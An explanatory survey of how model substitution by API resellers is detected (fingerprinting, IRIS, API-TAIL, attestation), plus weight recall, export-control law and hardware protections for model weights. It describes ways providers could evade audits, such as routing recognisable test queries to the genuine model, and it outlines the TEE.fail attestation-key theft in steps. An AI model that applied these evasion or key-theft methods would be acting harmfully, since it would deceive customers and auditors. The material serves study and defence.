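Customers often turn to unofficial resellers when they cannot afford a developer's prices or the developer does not serve their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Between September and December 2025 the team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, or 24 endpoints in all.

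The main test used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with a database of known models' answers to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did.

The eleven mismatches differ in how suspicious they look:

| Kind of mismatch | Endpoints | Example |
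|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B |
| Another DeepSeek model or version | 3 | "DeepSeek-Reasoner" matched DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason first |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | "GPT-5 mini" matched GPT-5 |

A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5 mini. Some of the last group may result from tool errors or careless routing. When the team tested the tool on services whose real models were known, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so tool error alone is unlikely to explain all eleven. But the test covered only three of the eight advertised models.

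Two resellers' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion weights, but scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. The gap should have been much larger if the small model had answered everything. The resellers may have mixed the two models, or the match may have been wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a medical exam fell from about 84% on Google's service to 37% on theirs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning. An identity check alone would have missed this drop in accuracy, which mattered more to a user than several of the mismatches did.

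The 45.83% comes from three services, and providers come and go (four of the 17 had closed by publication), so it is not an estimate for the whole market. It is still a reason to doubt results from papers that used such services, especially in safety research. On one test of harmful answers, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so a study that used a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

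### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten tasks, such as picking a random number, colour or animal, in four languages. When asked 30 times in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

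To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With p and q as the two models' answer frequencies and m as their average, it is

JSD = ½ Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q/m)

The divergence between two models' answers to a question is 0 if both give each answer with the same frequency and 1 if they never give the same answer. If one model always answers 42 and the other answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. An auditor averages the divergence over all the questions and accepts the provider's claim if the average is below a threshold.

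With all 40 combinations of task and language, the threshold can be set so that the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. Collecting the answers cost about $0.21 per model, which is cheap enough for routine screening. But a failed test needs a follow-up, because if 50 of 1,000 services were cheating, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 honest ones.

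Those error rates come from comparing a model with itself on the same mix of providers. Fingerprints were less stable across different providers. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers' versions of one model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The other 95% of those pairs are also beyond that point, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing it as a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show. Updated weights, disclosed quantisation or stored answers could innocently explain the differences. Even GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure, an official channel, were 0.39 apart, not far below the median of 0.46 for different models.

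The method also does not work on models that always reason before they answer, because it needs the model's immediate choice of word. *KBF* (2026) instead fingerprints a model by testing which facts it can and cannot recall. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by which tools it calls when it works as an agent, and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

### When only some requests go to a substitute

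Dilution is harder to detect because most of the answers are genuine. Zhang, Zhang and Qin look for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Their tool, IRIS, asks for short random strings and learns in advance how often the genuine model and a possible substitute give such answers. It then estimates the substituted share as

share = (f − a) / (q − a)

where f is the rate of unusual answers from the service, a is the genuine model's rate and q is the substitute's. If the genuine model gives unusual answers 2% of the time, the substitute 50% and the service 16.4%, the estimate is 0.144/0.48, or 30%.

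The team tested IRIS on artificial mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 queries, it detected 30% substitution in 85% of cases and falsely flagged 1.7% of honest services. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives, because their answers were too alike. Halving the substituted share roughly doubles the number of queries needed for models with distinctive answers, and quadruples it for very similar models.

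IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers of the same open-weight model, and attributes them to quantisation and low-level software. A difference alone is weak evidence of cheating if nearly every pair of providers differs.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore compare a service with a range of honest set-ups instead of a single reference. Their idea is that an honest change of settings makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, while partial substitution adds a few very surprising ones. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the test on closed models. It works like this:

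1. Send 200 different prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the genuine model over each answer and add up how surprising it finds the tokens. The surprise of a token is −log of the probability the model gave it.
3. Subtract the total surprise that the model would expect from its own writing, and divide by the standard deviation. This gives a score, z.
4. Find the temperature at which the z scores of all the answers add up to about zero, and use the scores at that temperature. This removes most of the effect of honest settings.
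5. Count the answers with a z above 3, and flag the service if there are more than a fixed number.

Suppose a 30-token answer has an expected surprise of 0.8 per token, with a variance of 1 per token. The expected total is 24 and the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5. An answer with a total surprise of 45 has a z of (45 − 24)/5.5, or about 3.8, and counts as atypical.

To set the limit in step 5, the team simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, system prompts and penalties for repetition. The limit is high enough that at most 5% of honest audits exceed it under any of them. The team then tried the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. In the main tests, a close relative of the advertised model wrote 10% of the answers:

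| Advertised model and answers | Atypical answers allowed | Power, 200 queries | Power, 400 queries | Worst false-alarm rate, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 3.5% |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.3% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.9% |

With 200 queries, the substitute writes about 20 answers. In the first row, the audit flags the service only if at least 8 answers are atypical. If all 180 genuine answers are typical, at least 8 of the substitute's 20 must be atypical. The substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, whose short answers often pass as typical of its successor, so the audit missed two out of three cheating services.

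Repeating the audit catches more such services but also raises more false alarms. If one flag in three independent audits were enough to accuse a provider, audits with a power of 0.33 would catch 1 − 0.67³, or 70%, of these services, but the highest false-alarm rate for an honest endpoint would rise from 3.5% to about 10%.

More queries do not always help. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer and giving long answers, tests with 400 queries never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another provider served the same model, the audit detected 10% substitution 93% of the time. How a provider runs the substitute can therefore matter as much as which model it is.

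The false-alarm rates come from 26 endpoints that the team classified as honest from their documentation and a short test. Nobody outside the companies running these endpoints knows for certain what they ran. The audit's results also depend heavily on which configurations it counts as honest. If these had not included repetition penalties, the audit would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time. A provider that openly added its own system prompt still failed 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long ones.

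The test is also poor at detecting undisclosed quantisation, because the configurations it treats as honest include quantised weights. Three providers that said they ran Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits almost never failed it. A customer who wants to check for full precision would do better with a strict comparison like Gao and colleagues', but one who only wants to rule out a different model needs a test that tolerates honest variation.

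### What the text cannot settle

A statistical test can show that a service's answers differ from a reference model's, but many causes can produce the same difference. An auditor who sees only text often cannot tell whether the provider quantised the weights, fine-tuned them or added a system prompt. Token probabilities give stronger evidence, and some services return them, but many return only text.

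Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The provider may have switched models the next day, or may use a different model for too few requests for the test to detect. A close enough imitation of the claimed model would also pass, since the tests measure differences in behaviour. Even a reliable test usually cannot show which model wrote a particular answer, such as a disputed piece of medical advice, because its evidence is spread over many answers.

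A provider that recognises the test questions can cheat by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a method without recognisable query patterns. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, but has not yet tested how much rewording changes the fingerprints. A provider can also train the substitute to pass the test. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

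An auditor of a closed model can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one, but has no independent copy of the model to check the developer's service against. If the developer quantised the model without saying so, outsiders could notice a change over time but could not show which version matched the original weights.

### Proof from the provider's hardware

Attestation would replace this guesswork with a signed statement from the machine that runs the model. To prove which model answered, the process has to link the statement to the user's own request:

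1. The developer publishes the hash of the model's weights.
2. Protected hardware at the provider computes the hash of the weights and software it loads, and signs both together with a random number that the user has just sent. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement.
3. The user checks the signature and the hashes, then encrypts the request so that only the program in the protected hardware can read it.
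4. That program runs the model and signs the answer.

Without the last two steps, a provider could use one genuine machine to produce statements and send customers' requests to a cheaper machine. The steps would make this detectable even if the provider diverted only one request in a thousand, because each substituted answer would lack a valid signature.

The user no longer has to take the provider's word, but has to trust others. The chip's manufacturer must have designed the protection properly and kept its signing keys safe. Someone must have checked that the software with the published hash runs the loaded weights and doesn't pass requests to another machine. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can examine the file, so the user also relies on the developer to say which model the file's hash belongs to. The hash can still show that the same file was used on two different days.

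A hash of the weights alone would also miss much of what customers care about, because it would be the same for two services that differ only in their system prompts or filters. That may be how the two Gemini routes differed. *the name is not the model* therefore argues that the statement should cover the whole system, including its settings and instructions. Developers may be reluctant to reveal these, but they could publish only a hash of them, which would let users detect changes without reading the contents.

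Providers have to adopt attestation before customers can use it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less demanding arrangement based on the short reasoning summaries that some models show users. A trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count the listed words in a published summary and check whether the counts fit the advertised model.

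This still requires the provider's cooperation and verifies only the summary. A provider could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. The user also has to trust the auditor, who must keep the word lists secret.

Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly would remove the need to trust a chip maker or an auditor. But in 2024 Gao and colleagues judged them far too slow for large language models, citing an experiment in which one proof for a small image network took 41 minutes. A customer who needs certainty now can run an open-weight model on their own machines, if they can afford the hardware and the task doesn't require a closed model.

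## Finding, limiting and recalling copies

People who run a model on their own machines can check which file they have, but its developer often cannot tell that they have it. This becomes a problem if someone discovers after release that the model is dangerous. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

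### Why nobody can be sure of a recall

The argument that a released or stolen model is beyond recall runs as follows:

1. Everyone who has the file can copy it again, and each copy is as good as the original.
2. The file sends out no signal that would give away its location.
3. Nobody has a complete list of the people who hold copies.
4. So nobody can be sure that every copy is gone, and one surviving copy can replace all the others.

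The more people hold a model file, the less likely a recall is to remove every copy. Suppose a developer asks all holders to delete the file, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of complying. With 100 holders, the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 10,000 holders, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 0.01%. These estimates are optimistic, because the people who most want a dangerous model are the least likely to delete it.

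OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. Servers often fetch the same file repeatedly, so there are fewer holders than downloads, but nobody knows how many fewer. A stolen model, by contrast, may have only one holder, who benefits from not sharing it. Police who found the thief could seize the file, but they could not prove that no other copy existed.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts itself but not a copy that someone has downloaded. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and that the company had to disable both models for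 every customer to comply. An order to a developer could not have the same effect on a model whose weights are public. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What can still limit a released model

Running a large model requires expensive chips, which limits who can use a copy, but storing the model does not require them. Even Kimi K3, at 5.6 TB, would fit on one large external hard drive. Someone with a copy can keep it for years and rent chips when they want to run it. Mistral's quantised Large 4 runs on just four chips. The need for chips therefore limits how many copies someone can run at once much more than whether they can run the model at all.

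Most people also download models from a few sites. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 post on the blog dri.es, notes that such a site controls its own security checks and access restrictions. The site could remove a dangerous model, and many casual users would not look for it elsewhere. It could also require people to log in before downloading, which would identify them but not anyone they passed the file to. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights were public about a week later.

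Removing the original model leaves the models derived from it online. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants. A hosting site could look for undeclared descendants with tests that check whether two models share an origin, but these would raise some false alarms.

Governments can order companies to take models down. In a September 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Chinmayi Sharma describes a dispute in Washington over Chinese open-weight models. The measures discussed included making companies liable for hosting the models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Such measures would work on businesses that obey the law and have assets in the United States, but would do little about copies on private computers or with hosts abroad. Licence terms are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues cite reports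 that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

A copy also loses commercial value as better models appear. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so a leaked closed model might keep its advantage for about that long. Some of its potential for misuse also fades, though more slowly. For example, a model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers once developers fix those flaws.

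A recall can therefore greatly reduce ordinary use of a model but hardly affect a determined holder. That may be enough if the main worry is careless businesses, but not if it is a small group that wants the model to do harm.

### What outsiders can observe

Nobody can search the world's disks for a file, but running models on a large scale takes chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should focus on chips for this reason. Data and algorithms are easy to duplicate, while advanced chips are physical objects made by very few manufacturers. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules about them would affect few other products.

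| What outsiders could observe | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who could train or run large models | Smuggled and resold chips, and every detail of what runs on them |
| Data-centre power use | Where a lot of computing happens | Small sites, and whether the work is training, serving customers or something other than AI |
| Cloud customers | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Customers behind front companies, and usually the model itself |
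| Reports from the chips | The amount of computing, the location, possibly the model | Older chips without the feature, and chips that someone has tampered with |

Power use and satellite images are much better at revealing a large training run than a single running copy. A modern data-centre chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts before cooling, as much as a sizeable town. The power company will know about it, and the building will show up on satellite images. A copy running on four chips needs a few kilowatts, about as much as an electric oven.

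Even a large data centre reveals little about which model it runs. A site serving a stolen model could draw the same power as an identical site serving a licensed one. A cloud provider can often tell from traffic patterns whether a customer is training a model or using one, but to identify the model it would have to inspect the customer's files or memory, which many contracts forbid and confidential computing is meant to prevent.

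### Chips that report how they are used

O'Gara and colleagues examine four kinds of hardware that could fill some of these gaps. Their study, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, describes proposals, not working systems.

In one proposal, chips would report facts about their workload that outsiders could verify, such as how much computing a training run used or whether someone had deployed a model. If the reports included a hash of the weights, they could identify the model directly. But a regulator with a list of forbidden hashes would catch only careless users, since changing a single weight produces a new hash. A list of permitted hashes would be harder to evade, but it would stop people from running any unapproved model.

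Another proposal is to encrypt the traffic between chips so that an auditor could verify which chips were working together and a regulator could cap the number. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed. A cap set for large training runs would not affect someone running an existing model on four chips.

A server could also check roughly where a chip is, for example by timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying a reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and replies from another machine. It also locates only the chip, and the model's holder can send the model to a different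 chip in minutes or hours.

Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which the issuer could decline to renew. This is the closest of the four to a recall, because it could stop a known offender's chips from running anything. But the offender would still have the file and could move it to unlicensed hardware.

All four mechanisms depend on chips that resist tampering by people who own them and can take them apart, possibly with a state's help. O'Gara and colleagues consider tamper resistance an open problem, along with protecting trade secrets and keeping costs down. New features also take years to reach the market, and chips already in use will not have them. The study recommends concentrating on the few developers that train the most advanced models, partly because governing them is more feasible than governing many small users. So even if the mechanisms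 worked as intended, they would help govern the training of new models much more than the copies of old ones.

### The American attempt to license weights

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, information and technology across borders (Cremean, 2026). Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export, which is why the June order covered Anthropic's own staff.

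In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for exporting advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, for exporting some model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the new control list entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

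The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered certain model weights produced abroad with American technology. It told cloud companies to be alert if they helped train such a model for a customer with a foreign parent company.

The rule exempted published weights, for which a licence would have achieved little because anyone abroad could already download them. It would not have stopped thieves, who would not have applied for a licence. Its main effect would have been on lawful transfers, such as a developer copying its model to a data centre overseas.

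The rule never had that effect. It came into force on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to a decision by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* that the head of the bureau had told officials not to enforce it. However, the text stayed in the regulations, and Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that companies had to weigh the risk of ignoring it for themselves.

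The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in the Federal Register, states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091.

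### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that repealed the licence for weights also introduced a new control on chips. Chinese companies had needed a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. For example, a company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre and download the finished weights.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,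 Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company that meets the conditions.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to train one model across several sites that are each below the limit.

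Four H100s reach only about 0.5% of the threshold. The rule may slow Chinese companies that want to use American chips to train large models or serve millions of customers. It will not prevent anyone from renting enough chips to run a few copies of a model they already have.

### What now applies to weights

The American export control list no longer has an entry for model weights. A developer does not need a licence just because its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, although sanctions and more general export rules could still apply to a particular transfer. The repealed entry never covered published weights, and the November rule affects them only through the chips that train or run them.

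Commerce can still require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. Lawfare called that order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips, and Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, calls it "unprecedented". Its legal basis is open to question, because customers who use a hosted model receive text, not the weights. If sending that text counts as exporting the model, the government has more power over closed models than the Diffusion Rule's entry for weights gave it. It would still have no comparable power over an open model that people abroad already have.

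### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that every copy or every developer has to pass through. Before release, only one company and its chosen hosts hold a model's weights, and a government can identify them all. Once the weights are public, a government can no longer control them at any single place. Training the next model still takes thousands of chips from a few suppliers.

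Chips may not remain a chokepoint, either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms instead of more computing power. Controls limited the chips available to Chinese companies, but DeepSeek still produced a highly competitive open-weight model. An August 2026 article in Just Security similarly argues that controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads when innovation spreads through open releases worldwide.

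Restricting one country's models also has less effect when other countries offer similar ones. The day after Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and a permissive licence. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Competition may partly explain why the government lifted the order, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards before then.

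### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If weights count as fully protected speech, the government would generally have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the restriction served a compelling purpose and was no broader than necessary.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question.

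Lawyers disagree about what this means for weights. One article in Lawfare argues that they deserve no such protection, because people read source code but use weights "solely as machine-readable instructions". *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also opposes protection. Another writer in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be a form of "pure speech" and to receive the protection of strict scrutiny, because they are models of human expression.

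Weights may count as expression even though people cannot read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, yet a recording of a song is clearly expression. But a recording reproduces something a performer chose to express, while a model can produce text that nobody at the company chose or foresaw. Researchers learn from studying weights, which strengthens the case for protecting their publication. This gives less support to a company that wants to send a secret file to an overseas data centre.

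Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating models as tools for expression, which receive some protection but less than speech itself. On this view, a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional, but many safety rules would not be.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless, so that it could survive either ruling. When governments have required licences for speech such as films, American courts have demanded clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Adding these requirements to a system for weights would make it somewhat slower and less flexible, but more likely to survive if a court ruled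 that weights are speech. A sudden order with little explanation, like the one Anthropic received, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

### Should governments restrict open release?

People who favour restrictions base their case on the fact that release is permanent. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, would let anyone download models of limited ability but allow only vetted organisations to use the most capable ones, through a controlled service. Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on ability and risk, and would allow an open release only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the dangers. They acknowledged in July 2025 that open models had not yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

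Opponents point to the benefits of openness, such as private use and independent research. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that supports new technology, argued that governments should punish specific harmful uses of AI, whether the model is open or closed. That works better for fraud than for a catastrophe, where punishment comes too late. Another Just Security article objects that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. Tech Policy Press warns that sweeping controls could make models harder to track, because developers and users might move to countries with looser rules.

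According to Sharma, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Toh and Jain list Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier, although OpenAI has also released open models. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and the closed developers sell access to their own models.

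Toh and Jain recount that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as models improved. Models were much weaker then, so that conclusion does not settle what to do about today's.

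Much of the disagreement is about two quantities that nobody knows well: how likely a release is to cause serious harm, and how much of that harm would happen anyway. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, so waiting has some value. Let p be the chance that a delay reveals a serious danger, H the harm that an open release would then have contributed to, r the share of that harm that would occur anyway through other models, and b the benefits lost by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

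p × H × (1 − r) > b

Suppose p is 2%, and H is 1,000 and b is 10 in the same unit. If no similar model is available, the left side is 20 and the developer should wait. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway, the left side falls to 4 and the developer should release the model. People who fear a catastrophe assume a very high H, and their opponents often assume that r is close to 1.

The value of r depends heavily on China, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot make many of the leading open-weight models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a commitment to open releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China restricted its developers, an American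 limit on open release would prevent more harm than it would today.

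## Tying a model to its hardware

A model file works on any suitable machine, which makes theft, unlicensed use and untracked copies hard to prevent. A developer could release a model in a form that works only on certain chips. Hinton's analogue machines would have this limit by nature, but digital chips need extra circuits or an unusual design to impose it. A model has to be portable during training, because its developer keeps saving it and moving it between chips, but a model that only answers questions can stay on the machine that will run it once it is there.

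Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, describe three ways to bind a model to hardware and point out that each step gives up flexibility for protection. A fourth design, the secure weight module, comes from *AI Security Priorities*. In order of how much portability they remove, the four are:

| Design | Where the model can run | State of development |
|---|---|---|
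| Confidential computing | On any chip that can prove it has the right protection | On sale |
| Secure weight module | Inside sealed devices that the developer has loaded | Proposal |
| Chip fingerprint | On one particular chip | Research |
| Weights built into a chip | On chips made for that model | Working demonstrator with a small model |

### Decrypting weights inside a protected area

Encryption protects a model file on a disk or on its way through a network, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment can copy them. Confidential computing closes this gap by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. It works roughly like this:

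1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to a server.
2. The server's hardware sets up the protected area, loads the software into it and signs an attestation of what it has loaded.
3. The developer's own system checks the attestation and sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but they cannot run it without the key. If the key is kept only in the protected area's memory, the server has to fetch it again after every restart, so the developer can withhold it from a customer or country it no longer trusts.

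The method stops both curious cloud company employees and intruders who have taken over the server's operating system. *AI Security Priorities* notes that it could also let customers run closed models on their own machines. A hospital could then use one without sending patient records to the developer, and the developer would not have to give the hospital readable weights.

Large cloud companies and chip makers already sell confidential computing, and Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support it. But most models run without it, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which cites measurements of 10 to 20% more delay when it is used. Companies also have to manage keys for large numbers of machines, and different makers' attestations have no common format. Engineers cannot look inside the protected area, which makes faults and break-ins harder to investigate. In *AI Security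 Priorities*, industry and government experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, but not among the ten most cost-effective.

The protection also has to cover every machine that handles the weights. Jain and colleagues report that it can cover at most one rack of Nvidia chips and does not extend to the network links between racks. One rack is enough to run most models, so this limit matters more for training, which can take thousands of chips.

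### Scattering the weights in memory

Even with confidential computing switched on, an Nvidia graphics chip keeps the weights unencrypted in its own memory, because it reads them for every token and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. The chip controls which programs may read that memory, but someone who attached a probe to the hardware could bypass those controls.

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make a stolen copy of this memory harder to use, though it does not tie the model to a chip. Ordinary software stores weights in long unbroken stretches, which a thief could use to rebuild the model. The team rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours from a copy of the memory, knowing the model's architecture and one correct answer.

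CloakLM scatters the weights across the memory in 2-megabyte blocks and records where each one went. A 64-megabyte piece of the model fills 32 blocks, which can be arranged in 32 × 31 × … × 1, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orders. With the blocks scattered, the same attack could not rebuild even a piece of that size in the time allowed.

The tool also fills idle capacity on the connection between the processor and the graphics chip to leave less for a thief. This slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Models with 8 to 30 billion weights took 9 to 36 seconds longer to load, then ran at their normal speed.

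Eight minutes will not deter a patient thief, so most of the benefit comes from scattering the blocks. The team's attack tried one order after another until the model gave the right answer. The numbers are still readable, and an attacker who could tell from them which blocks belonged together would need far fewer attempts. An intruder who controls the server's operating system could look up where each block went. Jain and colleagues exclude such intruders from their threat model and claim only to make an attack harder.

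### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas, or trusted execution environments (TEEs), of current Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, but the attack also requires skill, control of the operating system and physical access to the server.

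Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, explain that the processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but always in the same way. If a processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted versions are identical. An eavesdropper cannot read the data but can see when something repeats. The team used this to steal the key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations:

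1. They put a small circuit board between the processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic.
2. They changed the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that module.
3. They had the processor sign an attestation. The signing program works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it looks up an entry in a table.
4. They matched the encrypted entries in the traffic to the encrypted table, which revealed the secret number and from it the signing key.

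For instance, if the program handles four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number. One signature was enough to obtain the key.

With the key, the team could sign false attestations for any machine. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection, by presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. A developer that sends its decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation could therefore send it to a thief.

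Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent such attacks, and neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The companies had never promised full protection against people with physical access, but some customers had relied on their products for it anyway, partly because an earlier study put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000.

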